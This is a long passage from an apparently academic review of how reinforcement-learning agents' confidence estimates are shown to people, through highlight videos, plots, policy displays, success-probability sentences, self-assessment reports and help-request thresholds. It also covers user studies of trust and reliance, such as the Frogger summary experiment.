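Zollo and Zemel's rule for the wine bottle used a confidence score to stop a robot without involving anyone. Designers can also pass the estimate to a person as a video, a display, a sentence or a request for help. Each form gives the person different information, and a score that works in one form can mislead in another.

### Highlight summaries

Watching an agent play whole games takes a long time, and most of its behaviour is routine. A highlight summary is a short video of selected moments. Amir and Amir selected them by importance. For their 2020 Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio adapted the method to several other measures, including execution certainty:

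1. Rank the observations by evenness and start from one end of the ranking, depending on whether the summary should show certain or uncertain moments.
2. Find a recorded game in which the agent received that observation, and cut a clip of 21 steps, with 10 steps on either side of the key moment. In Frogger this lasts about five seconds.
3. When the number of clips reaches a limit, usually four, compare each new candidate with the clips already chosen and keep the most varied set.
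4. Fade each clip in and out around the key moment. Sequeira and Gervasio added this step because viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of a clip was the highlight.

The third step measures variety by multiplying the largest distance between any two clips by the smallest. In Frogger, the distance is the difference in game score between the two key moments. Suppose the limit is three clips, and the chosen ones come from moments with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their variety is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Replacing the clip at 0.2 with a candidate at 0.5 raises the variety to 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, which is higher than replacing either of the other clips would give.

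This formula contains only distances, so a moderately uncertain moment can replace a very uncertain one. The formula also depends on a good measure of distance. Two clips of a frog trapped by cars count as different if one is from level one and the other from level three, while two unrelated situations with the same score count as identical.

A video summary doesn't show how often the moments in it occur. The best Frogger agent had 33 certain observations and 8 uncertain ones, but a viewer sees four clips in either case. Four clips contain 84 steps. The agent's 2,000 test games averaged 288 steps each, so the video shows about one step in 7,000.

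Clips of uncertain moments can also fail to show the uncertainty. Sequeira and Gervasio computed evenness from the training and test games together but took clips only from the test games, to avoid showing mistakes that the agent made while exploring. The agent was effectively greedy by then, so the viewer sees it make one move without hesitation, and the clip doesn't show the other moves it made after the same observation during training.

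Some of the summaries showed two clips from the certain end of a ranking and two from the uncertain end. Another used six clips, one for each type of moment in the study. A third kind showed one continuous sequence of up to 80 steps, from a low point to a high point in the agent's estimated value. To choose this sequence, the program maps which observations followed which, finds the most likely path from the low point to each high point, and picks the path with the highest product of probability and final value. Every such sequence ends at a high point, so the clip would show the agent getting out of trouble even if it rarely does.

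### Plotting the score beside the replay

Highlight summaries do not show the scores used to select the clips. The IxDRL toolkit has a graphical tool that shows these scores, replays each run, and plots the measures over time. A user can pick a measure, such as Confidence, and sort all the runs by their average score.

Sorting by averages helps users find runs that were unusual throughout, but it can miss brief events. The StarCraft II runs lasted about 1,600 steps on average. If Confidence drops by 1.5 for 20 steps, the average for a run of that length falls by only about 0.02. A user who sorts by averages would therefore probably miss a drop like the one Sequeira and Gervasio found for the Banshees.

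A plot shows when a score changed but not what else changed in the scene. To show this, the toolkit applies SHAP to a second model that predicts the score from features of the scene, as in the Banshee example. SHAP starts from this model's average prediction, adds a scene's features one at a time, and records how much each changes the prediction. Each feature's effect depends on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

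Suppose a model predicts the road-crossing agent's Confidence, and its average prediction is 0.4. In one scene there are cars to the north and west, and the model predicts −0.5. With information about only the northern car, it would predict 0.1, and with information about only the western car, 0.3. Adding the northern car first gives changes of −0.3 for north and −0.6 for west. Adding the western car first gives −0.1 for west and −0.8 for north. The average changes are −0.55 for north and −0.35 for west, which add up to the full drop of 0.9.

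For StarCraft II, Sequeira and Gervasio trained a separate model for each of 13 measures on a random 80 percent of all the steps and tested it on the rest. Two models predicted poorly and were left out of the analysis. The others probably look somewhat more accurate than they are, because consecutive steps in a run are nearly identical and a random split puts some of them in the training data and their neighbours in the test data. Testing on whole runs that were kept out of training would be stricter.

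SHAP explains the second model's prediction, not the agent's own calculation. It can give a feature a large share because that feature tends to accompany low Confidence, even if the agent's network doesn't use it. A designer with a simulator could check by changing only that feature and seeing whether Confidence changes. Sequeira and Gervasio say the current toolkit is for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, and that they are developing interfaces for operators.

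### Letting the user question the policy

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, designed a display called PolicyExplainer for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. It ranks states by how critical they are, measured as the best Q-value minus the average, as Huang and colleagues did. For each state it shows a row of tiles, one per action, coloured by Q-value, with a border around the action the policy chooses. Other panels show the features of the state and the path the agent would take from there.

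In one example, a robot can carry two boxes but has learned to carry only one at a time. A user notices that the robot passes the second box without picking it up. The tiles for that state show that picking up the box has a slightly lower Q-value than moving on, which is consistent with the robot's choice.

The user can also ask three kinds of question by clicking on actions or dragging between them. PolicyExplainer uses a decision tree to answer them, a model that makes each prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Mishra and colleagues trained the tree to reproduce the policy, and it matched at least 99 percent of the agent's choices.

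- For "why this action?", the display gives the tests that lead to the action in this state. For the robot, they might be that it is holding a box and that the goal is to the east.
- For "why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action, and shows the tests for both.
- For "when does the agent take this action?", it shows the three sets of tests that cover the most states.

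These answers describe when an agent takes an action, but not whether the action is right. If a person asked why the road-crossing agent with the mistyped reward turns back at the last lane, the answer would be that it is in the last lane. The second kind of answer also depends on units, because the display measures similarity by the straight-line distance between lists of features. If one feature is a cell count in the thousands and another runs from 0 to 1, the cell count largely determines which state is the most similar.

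The tiles show the size of a value gap but not how much experience it is based on. The display also requires features that people can read, so it does not work for an agent that observes raw images. If there are too many states to list, it uses only those that score highly on importance, and the rules it finds may not hold for other states.

### Stating a probability of success

Someone without technical training may find a sentence easier to use than coloured tiles. Schroeter and colleagues use a template to generate such sentences. In one of their tasks, a simulated drone has to find a mailbox, and one explanation is that the drone moved left because this has a 97 percent probability of success, while moving right has only 88 percent.

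For this to be true, about 97 of every 100 runs in which the drone moves left from that spot should end at the mailbox, and about 88 of every 100 in which it moves right. But the method doesn't count runs. It calculates the percentage from the Q-value:

P = (1 − σ) [½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1]

Here R is the reward for success and σ is a setting that allows for chance. Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The formula comes from tasks with a single reward at the end, where Q is about Rγⁿ if the reward is n steps away. The logarithm of Q/R then indicates how far away the reward is. The factor of ½ and the added 1 have no basis in probability theory. Schroeter and colleagues say these two adjustments shift the results into a more plausible range.

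The formula therefore confuses a distant success with an unlikely one. The following examples use a reward of 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a σ of 0:

| Situation | Q-value | True chance of success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success, immediately | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Certain success, 22 steps away | 9.8 | 100% | 50% |
| Immediate success or nothing | 55 | 55% | 87% |
| Immediate success or nothing | 10 | 10% | 50% |

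A guaranteed success 22 steps away gets the same score as an immediate attempt that succeeds one time in ten. The comparison between moves is more reliable than the percentages, because a higher Q-value never gives a lower percentage. The drone's explanation correctly shows that its estimates favour left over right.

The logarithm is undefined for negative Q-values, so Schroeter and colleagues first rescale the values for each state to run from just above 0 to R. The action with the highest value then appears almost certain to succeed, however bad it is. If cars block all four ways out, the road-crossing agent's still slightly inaccurate estimates might range from −100 to −98. After rescaling, the move valued at −98 has a "success probability" of almost 100 percent, although it ends in a collision. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has failed to learn its task can still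 produce high percentages.

They also applied the method to a task that never ends, in which a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one. Here the formula uses the largest reward available in a single step as R. It is unclear what event the percentage refers to, since there is no final success or failure to count.

*Explainable robotic systems* (2020), an earlier paper on the same approach, also describes learning success probabilities separately while the agent learns its Q-values. This takes more memory, but it estimates success directly instead of converting a Q-value, which also reflects delay.

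### Reporting several kinds of confidence

A single percentage can't show whether an agent's confidence is low because the task is hard or because the agent is poorly equipped for it. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) separates such reasons into five factors. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), researchers had so far worked out two of them, *outcome assessment* (how good the results are likely to be) and *solver quality* (how capable the agent's planning method is).

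Israelsen and colleagues developed the solver-quality score in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018). The score compares a planner's rewards in simulation with the rewards expected from a trusted planner on the same task. Running the trusted planner every time could take too long, so two neural networks predict the mean and standard deviation of its rewards. In one experiment, the trusted planner looked eight steps ahead, and the planners being scored looked three steps and one step ahead.

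A delivery truck's report might read, "I have fair confidence in a good result and high confidence in my planner." The first half is accurate if most simulated deliveries go reasonably well, and the second if the planner does about as well as the trusted planner would. The second half can be accurate even on a hopeless task, since both planners may fail equally often.

In one study, people received these scores as ratings on a verbal scale and decided whether to send the truck. A rating such as "fair" is easy to read but gives no frequency that a user could check. The ratings also cover only part of what could go wrong because, as *A Factor-Based Framework* explains, the two scores assume the remaining factors are ideal. If the agent has misunderstood the task, both scores can be high for the wrong task.

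*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) focuses on the same two factors and on reports an agent makes before it starts a task. Such a report can help someone decide whether to assign the task, but it does not change if something goes wrong later.

In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, Frasca and Scheutz (2022) had a robot estimate its chance of success, the action most likely to fail and the time it would need. The robot records how often each of its actions succeeded under given conditions and how long it took. To assess a new task, it simulates the sequence of actions many times, using this record to draw a success or failure and a duration for each action.

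Suppose a robot has to drive to a table, pick up a part and deliver it, and these actions succeed 95, 90 and 99 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole task succeeds in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 85 percent, of simulations, and 62 percent of the failures occur at the pickup. The robot could then report, "I have an 85 percent chance of finishing, and I am most likely to fail when picking up the part." Both parts of this report refer to events that people can count, and the second also suggests where a person should stand ready to help.

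Simulation has an advantage over multiplying the success rates. As Frasca and Scheutz point out, one action can cause trouble several actions later, and a simulation that tracks the state can reveal this. But it can't reveal problems missing from the robot's description of its actions. If the robot's record covers only dry floors, the 85 percent is weak evidence of its chances on a wet one.

### When asking is worth the cost

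A designer can also have the agent decide when to involve a person. Suppose the agent's intended action is right with probability p, a wrong action costs C and asking a person costs c. Acting alone then costs (1 − p)C on average. If the person always gives the right answer, asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

(1 − p)C > c, or p < 1 − c/C

If an error is 20 times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever it has less than a 95 percent chance of being right.

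People also make mistakes. If the person is right with probability h, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − h)C, and the threshold falls to h − c/C. With a person who is right 97 percent of the time, the agent in the example should ask only when its confidence is below 0.92.

This calculation needs the probability that the action is right, and few of the scores in the earlier sections measure that. An overconfident agent asks too rarely. If only 70 percent of its actions are right when it reports a probability of 0.96, it acts alone and incurs an average loss of 6, when asking would have incurred a loss of 1.

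The loss from an error also changes from moment to moment, and is zero when the alternatives are equally good. An accurate value gap can supply C for each observation.

### Keeping every plausible action

*Conformal prediction* is another way to set the threshold. It needs a set of past cases with known right answers, but the scores do not have to be calibrated. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a method called KnowNo, which keeps every action that scores above a cut-off. If more than one action remains, the robot asks a person for help.

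To find the cut-off, the designer collects n situations, has a person label the right action in each, and records the score the agent gave that action. Suppose there are 99 situations and the designer accepts missing the right action 10 percent of the time. The cut-off is then the tenth-lowest of the 99 scores. In general, for an accepted error rate ε, the cut-off is the kth-lowest score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down.

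If a new situation comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, a 10 percent chance. The right action therefore stays in the set at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the scores are.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. If the road-crossing agent gives north 0.81, east 0.11, west 0.05 and south 0.03, only north remains, so the agent goes north. If the scores are 0.62, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05, both north and east remain, so the agent asks. The guarantee still holds when the scores are poor, but the sets get larger and the agent asks more often.

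In KnowNo, a language model suggests several next actions and labels each with a letter, adding an option for "none of these". Each action's score is the probability that the model assigns to its letter, which avoids comparing the probabilities of texts of different lengths. For example, if a person asks the robot to put a bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls, one metal and one plastic, both options may pass the cut-off. The robot then asks which bowl the person means.

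The guarantee requires new situations to resemble the labelled ones, as recalibration does, and the labels to be correct. It also covers success at the task only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

The 90 percent is also an average over situations. If a tenth of the cases involve fast cars, the agent could lose the right action in all of them and still meet the guarantee by keeping it whenever cars are slow. The guarantee also does not mean that the agent is right in 90 percent of the cases where it acts alone. If it acts alone in 60 of 100 situations and all ten misses are among them, it is right in only 50 of those 60, or 83 percent.

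If the right action has an independent 90 percent chance of being in the set at each of ten steps, it is in the set at all ten steps only 35 percent of the time. KnowNo therefore offers a version that calibrates on whole tasks, using the lowest score the right action received at any step. This keeps the guarantee for the whole task but lowers the cut-off, so the robot asks for help more often.

Ties can also lead to needless questions, since two equally good actions may both pass the cut-off.

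### Asking while the agent is still learning

An agent that is still learning can reuse an answer, so asking may be worthwhile even when the threshold above isn't met. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes a method for agents that learn by copying a teacher. The agent asks for a demonstration when its confidence in an action is low or when the situation is too different from those it has seen. In a simulated driving task, it needed fewer demonstrations than when the teacher decided when to give them. The teacher can also correct the agent after a mistake, which matters because an agent that asks only when its confidence is low won't ask about mistakes it makes confidently.

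*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) presents RCMP, a method in which the agent asks for advice when its epistemic uncertainty is high. RCMP uses a network with several heads, like the one Osband and colleagues built. For each action, it computes the variance of the heads' Q-values, then averages these variances over the actions. If the average is above a threshold and advice is still available, the agent asks what to do and follows the answer for one step. Otherwise it explores as usual.

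The advisers in the tests were programs: an optimal policy for a small grid with holes, and an agent that had already learned Pong. With a limited amount of advice, RCMP agents did better than agents that received advice at random, through importance advising, or not at all. Importance advising also requires the adviser to watch the learner at every step, whereas an RCMP agent decides when to ask, which would suit a person with little time.

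The thresholds, 0.11 for the grid and 0.1 for Pong, depend on the scale of the rewards. The average over actions also includes moves the agent has already ruled out. If the heads all rate north as best but differ on how bad the other moves are, the agent may use its budget on a question it can answer itself.

*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human adviser with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The method, SAGE, queries this model for an action whenever the entropy of the learner's policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions, exceeds a threshold. The learner carries out the suggested action and trains on it. After training, the learner acts without the vision-language model.

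The learner queried the vision-language model on only 1.2 to 13.3 percent of training steps across six tasks, mostly early in training. In a card-matching task, the learner reached the maximum score of 1, although the model scored 0 when it played alone. The learner had to train on the model's answers, because when it only carried them out, its scores were near or below zero in all six tasks. In a task with a gap in a field of lava, advice lowered the score from 0.945, for an agent that learned from reward alone, to 0.688 for the SAGE agent. These scores are averages over only three training runs.

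As Bonetta and colleagues note, evenness can also be high because several actions are good, and it does not show whether the adviser's answer will help. A low value can be worse, because a learner that copies a wrong adviser becomes more certain of the mistake and less likely to ask about it again.

In an arithmetic card game, the learner queried its adviser, a vision-language model, on at most 2.7 percent of training steps, but its best average score was 0 out of 10. The query rate may be low partly because stored answers were reused when the same state recurred. With a different vision-language model as adviser, the learner reached the full 10, even though that model played worse on its own than the first.

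## What people conclude from what they are shown

People who watch a highlight summary or read a confidence report have to judge an agent from very little evidence. Some experiments measure how much they say they trust the agent. Others measure whether they rely on it at the right moments, or how well the person and the agent perform together. Results can differ between these measures. For example, a report that makes people trust a robot more may also lead them to leave it in control just before it fails.

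### The Frogger study

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the summaries of their three Frogger agents on viewers. The *optimized* agent played best, the *high-vision* agent saw cars from too far away, and the *fear-water* agent stayed off the river.

Each agent had eleven kinds of summary. Six had four clips of one type of moment: certain, uncertain, frequent, infrequent, high-value or low-value. Three had two clips from each end of one ranking, such as two certain and two uncertain moments. The other two were the six-clip summary, with one clip of each type, and the continuous sequence.

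The researchers recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and gave them $7.50 each. After a five-question quiz on the rules of Frogger, each person saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, picked at random. For each kind, videos of the three agents appeared side by side. The researchers excluded five people who had answered at most two quiz questions correctly or had finished in under six minutes. This left 77 people, and between 36 and 50 sets of answers for each kind of summary.

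Viewers marked the regions of the screen where each agent spent most of its time and the regions where it needed practice. They also rated, on a five-point scale, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio compared these answers with the share of time each agent spent in each region during test games, the number of times it died there, the average level it reached and the average number of lives it lost per game.

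### Two measures of distance from the truth

For the questions about regions, the researchers converted both the answers and the real figures into probabilities with a softmax rule. They then calculated the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two distributions P and Q:

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

Here H is the entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The same quantity measures disagreement between two ensemble members, but here it compares the viewers' estimate with how the agent actually divides its time. If an agent spends 70 percent of its time on the road and 10 percent in each of the other three regions, and viewers think it divides its time evenly over the four, the distance is 0.15. If they think it spends the 70 percent on the river and 10 percent in each of the other regions, the distance is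 0.37.

For the two ratings, they rescaled the answers and the real results to run from 0 to 1, treated each as a bell curve, and calculated the *Hellinger distance* h between the curves:

h² = 1 − √[2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)] · exp[−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/4(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

The means are μ₁ and μ₂, and the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the distance is 0.34 for means 0.2 apart and 0.63 for means 0.4 apart. This measure also runs from 0 to 1, but 0.3 on one scale does not represent the same error as 0.3 on the other.

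### Clips of certain and uncertain moments

The table gives the distances for the three kinds of summary based on execution certainty, where lower is better. The first six rows use the Hellinger distance and the last six use the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Question | Agent | Certain moments | Uncertain moments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reach advanced levels? | Optimized | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
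| | High-vision | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| | Fear-water | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Does it need help? | Optimized | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| | High-vision | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | Fear-water | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Where does it spend its time? | Optimized | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| | High-vision | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| | Fear-water | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Where does it need practice? | Optimized | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
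| | High-vision | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| | Fear-water | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The clearest benefit of showing both certain and uncertain moments came when viewers judged whether the optimized agent needed help. The distance was 0.04 with both, compared with 0.41 with certain moments alone and 0.37 with uncertain moments alone. Sequeira and Gervasio report that viewers who saw only uncertain moments underestimated this agent. But viewers gave the best answers about where the high-vision agent spent its time when they saw only uncertain moments, and about where the optimized agent needed practice when they saw only certain ones.

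Much of this pattern may come from where the clips take place. The high-vision agent spent most of its time on the road, and its uncertain moments were mainly there, near the left edge of the screen. Its certain moments resembled those of the optimized agent, which were mostly on the river. Viewers who assumed that an agent spends its time where the clips show it would have been right when shown the uncertain moments (0.04) and wrong when shown the certain ones (0.70).

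The same explanation fits the answers about practice. The optimized agent was most consistent on the river, but 2,395 of its 3,460 deaths happened there. The clips of moments when the agent was certain therefore drew attention to the region where it died most often, although Sequeira and Gervasio describe such moments as parts of the task that the agent has learned well.

Viewers could also compare the three agents with each other, so the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence across agents instead of regions. On the question about levels, the divergence was 0.09 with certain moments, 0.04 with uncertain ones and 0.23 with both. On the question about help, it was 0.02, 0.21 and 0.06, in the same order. Certain moments alone gave a lower, and so better, result than the mixture on both questions. Someone choosing between agents may therefore need a different summary from someone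 judging a single agent.

Mixing also helped when moments were chosen by frequency instead of certainty. Two frequent and two infrequent moments again gave a distance of 0.04 for whether the optimized agent needed help, and they did better than the certainty mixture on where the optimized and high-vision agents needed practice (0.01 and 0.04). Selecting these clips requires only a count of how often the agent received each observation.

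### Why six kinds of clip did not help more

Viewers were least confident in their answers after watching the summary with one clip of each type. This summary also gave a poor comparison of the agents' levels, with a distance of 0.52, mainly because of the high-vision agent. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people, and that the clips of infrequent and uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were.

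They describe the perceptions from this summary as poor overall, which is too strong. Its six distances for regions averaged 0.27, slightly better than the 0.30 for the mixture of certain and uncertain moments. Its distance was only 0.09 for whether the optimized agent needed help.

Viewers were most confident after watching the continuous sequence, but confidence differed little between the summaries, and the test for an overall effect (p = 0.047) did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01. The continuous sequence gave good comparisons between agents, but its distance for the high-vision agent's level was 0.91.

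### Problems with the standard of truth

No summary seemed to help viewers judge the fear-water agent's overall aptitude. The distances were 0.98 or 0.99 for all eleven kinds of summary. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the agent's limited behaviour, which left little variety for the summaries to show.

The formula could also explain the distances of 0.98 and 0.99. This agent never got past level one and lost all three lives in each of its 2,000 test games, so its results did not vary. The Hellinger distance approaches 1 when one of the two curves narrows to a spike, wherever the other is centred. If the viewers' answers were centred exactly on the truth with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the agent's results had a standard deviation of 0.001, the distance would still be 0.95. Near-perfect answers could therefore have scored almost the same as bad ones, so the distances are weak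 evidence of whether the summaries helped.

The standard for the question about practice counts deaths in each region. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never went there. A viewer who answered that it needed practice on the river would therefore have been wrong by this measure, even though Sequeira and Gervasio say that jumping onto the logs was the agent's greatest difficulty.

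The measure also leaves out lives lost by running out of moves, which were 70 percent of the high-vision agent's losses. Viewers who thought the agent needed practice on the road because it spent too long there got no credit for noticing this.

The clips probably also hid the fear-water agent's main weakness. Its actions were most uncertain on the logs, but it did not jump onto them in the test games, so a summary of its uncertain moments had to show other situations.

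### What the study tested

Participants believed they were watching human players, and they saw no certainty score. The study therefore tests whether certainty is a good way to choose clips, not whether telling people an agent's certainty improves their judgement. If participants had known that a program was playing, they might have expected different faults.

All the summaries used selected moments, and no comparison group watched random clips. The study can therefore show that the choice of clips changes people's opinions, but not that choosing by certainty is better than choosing at random. Sequeira and Gervasio also publish the distances without margins of error, so small differences may be noise.

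The researchers also caution that viewers may have judged each agent against the other two on the page, or against their own idea of how people normally play Frogger. They suggest adding overall performance figures to the clips and a short description of what each clip shows. A caption such as "one of 8 uncertain situations out of 348" would correct the impression that an agent is always in trouble, but the study did not test captions.

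### Other studies of summaries and displays

Two user studies from 2018 showed people moments chosen by differences in value. In the HIGHLIGHTS study, people watched clips of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. In the other study, people saw critical states for two Pong policies, one trained much more than the other, and then said whether they trusted each policy and whether they would take over from it in a series of situations.

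Sequeira and Gervasio summarize both results as positive, without giving their size. Clips of important moments helped viewers rank the Pacman agents correctly more than clips chosen in other ways did, and seeing critical states led people to an appropriate level of trust in the Pong policies. The Pong study came closer to measuring reliance, because it asked people when they would take control. In both studies, however, the agents differed mainly in how much training they had. A viewer who can tell a less trained agent from a more trained one may still miss a specific fault in an otherwise capable agent.

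Finding a specific fault may require looking for counterexamples. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users describe an event and retrieve clips of it. Users could check a guess about what triggers a behaviour by retrieving clips of the suspected trigger and watching what followed. Three of the eight ASQ-IT participants proposed hypotheses about behaviours the study had not introduced, while the HIGHLIGHTS group kept to the examples from the first task.

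One participant said that even 100 videos would not help, because the aim was to refute a hypothesis. According to the study, confirmation bias may also have made some people needlessly confident, but the sample was too small to give this observation much weight.

Mishra and colleagues evaluated PolicyExplainer, which shows Q-values as coloured tiles and answers questions about the policy. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both this display and a text version that answered the same questions. They studied nine explanations of a simulated taxi's choices with each version and told the researcher when they thought they had understood.

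The students rated the display much better than the text explanations. On ease of understanding and on mental effort, the display's lowest rating was above the text's highest. The students also said the display increased their trust more. Average times for the three kinds of question were 40 to 59 seconds with the display and 56 to 98 seconds with the text, but these are hard to compare because several students gave up on the text explanations.

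These results show which explanations the students preferred. Nobody tested whether the students could predict the taxi's next move or recognize a bad one, so a clear but misleading explanation could have received the same ratings. The taxi also behaved sensibly, so higher trust was harmless in this case, but a good display should lower trust in a faulty agent.

The students did use PolicyExplainer freely with a faulty agent, the robot that carries only one box at a time. All ten found this the most interesting task, and the explanations helped them understand the robot's odd behaviour. In a separate evaluation, three researchers who study HIV and vaccines tried the display with an agent that recommends drugs. One suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values. Mishra and colleagues did not build that version, which would have to show what the confidence refers to.

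### Robots that report their own confidence

Experiments on machine self-confidence give people a report and record what they do. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes one with 255 people recruited online. They saw maps of deliveries in which a truck had to reach its goal without being caught by a pursuer, and decided whether to authorize or cancel each delivery. Each group received a report on the likely outcome, a report on the quality of the truck's planner, both, or neither.

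Participants earned money for each successful delivery, lost a little for each one they cancelled and lost much more for each one they approved that ended in capture, so approving everything would have been a poor strategy. The group with both reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, which is a gain in joint performance.

The same group reported slightly more trust in the truck. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* interprets this small increase as a sign that people's expectations matched the truck's real ability on a difficult task. But a small increase is appropriate only if trust was slightly too low to begin with, and comparing average trust cannot establish that.

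In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, debris and craters. The map showed only the area around the robot and the parts it had already explored. At any time, participants could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself or abort the mission. Debris could knock the robot off course while it was driving itself, and falling into a crater ended the task.

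Each participant did some tasks without a report and others with a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", which rated confidence on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". In half of the conditions, the rating came from 100 simulations of the robot's policy on that map, and in the other half the program picked it at random. The researchers also had some robots follow their policy and others make a random move half the time.

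The random reports are the most useful part of this design, because they separate the effect of seeing a report from the effect of seeing an accurate one. The three kinds of outcome gave different results:

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Joint performance | Fewer failures with simulation-based reports than with none (p < 0.0001) |
| Trust | Slightly higher ratings, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for capability, p = 0.25 for reliability) |
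| Reliance | More driving by hand after "bad" and "very bad" reports, more driving by the robot after better ones |

Conlon and colleagues call the effect on failures moderate, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22. But their chi-squared value of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15 (√(19.8/904)). Their test also treats the tasks as independent although each person did several, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

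Fewer failures also do not necessarily mean more successes. People aborted more missions when they saw a report, perhaps because they learned from it that the task was hard. An abort lost 3 of the 5 points available for a mission and a failure lost all 5, so aborting was sensible only if the robot would otherwise have failed.

According to the abstract, reports led to small increases in trust, but neither increase was statistically significant. The quality of the robot's driving had a far larger effect, with participants rating their trust about one standard deviation higher when the robot drove well than when it drove badly. People who can watch a robot work may base their trust mostly on what they see it do.

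To measure reliance, the researchers subtracted the person's moves from the robot's and divided by the total. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is 0.5. Participants adjusted their reliance to match the robot's report, even when the report was random. They had little other information at the start of a mission, but the finding means that a bad self-assessment can mislead people about as easily as a good one can help them.

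The bonus scheme gives a rough idea of what correct reliance would have been. Each manual move cost 0.1 points, so driving 30 squares by hand left 2 of the 5 points, the same as an abort. Leaving the robot in control for the whole mission was therefore worthwhile if its chance of success was above 40 percent. A report of "fair", which meant roughly even chances, was a reason to let it drive, and the results show that people gave the robot more control after "fair" reports than after "bad" ones. (The calculation ignores the option of taking over only near a hazard.)

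The simulation-based reports may have been too optimistic for some robots. Conlon and colleagues describe simulations that used the robot's normal policy, but in half of the study's conditions the robot made random moves half the time. In those conditions, a report of "good" would describe a robot that drove better than the one the participant had.

### When the score appears beside an answer

More recent experiments show people confidence scores next to an AI system's answers to separate questions. This is simpler than supervising an agent, whose early mistakes can affect everything that follows, but it allows more exact measures of reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures reliance in cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. In these cases, *over-reliance* is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and *under-reliance* is the share of right AI answers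 that the person does not switch to.

Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. The table shows how three invented displays could affect the result:

| Display | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 20% | 64 |
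| The same low score every time | 24 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 60% | 52 |
| A lower score mostly when the AI is wrong | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 25% | 25% | 75 |

The constant warning halves over-reliance, but the person gets fewer answers right than with no score. This display would look like a success in an experiment that measured only over-reliance or only trust.

A score can still be useful if people learn how to read it. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10 percent. They judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. Some saw overconfident scores, some underconfident ones, and some a reversed score that was higher when the AI was less accurate. Their judgements improved steadily in all of these conditions.

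People can correct for a biased score, at least when they get feedback after every answer and the bias stays the same. But someone supervising a robot may see the outcomes of only a few missions, and the bias in its score can change during a run. The language-model agents Lin and colleagues studied were often underconfident at first and overconfident later, so a correction learned from early steps would make a user's judgement of late steps worse.

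People also weigh an AI's answer against their own confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI system on visual reasoning puzzles. Participants who were least sure of their first answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for those who were most sure. The odds of switching fell by 42 percent with each extra point on the five-point confidence scale. The analysis was exploratory and concerns people's own confidence, not a score on the screen, but it suggests that a display will have the least influence on users who are sure of themselves, whether or not they are right.

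A displayed score might also change how sure people are. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) tested this by asking participants to predict people's income and rate their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and rated their confidence in the joint decision. In another arrangement, the final decision went to whichever of the two was more confident. That rule rewards overconfidence. If a person is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence, while the AI is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 90, the AI decides every case and joint accuracy falls to 60 percent.

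### Correcting overtrust or lowering justified trust

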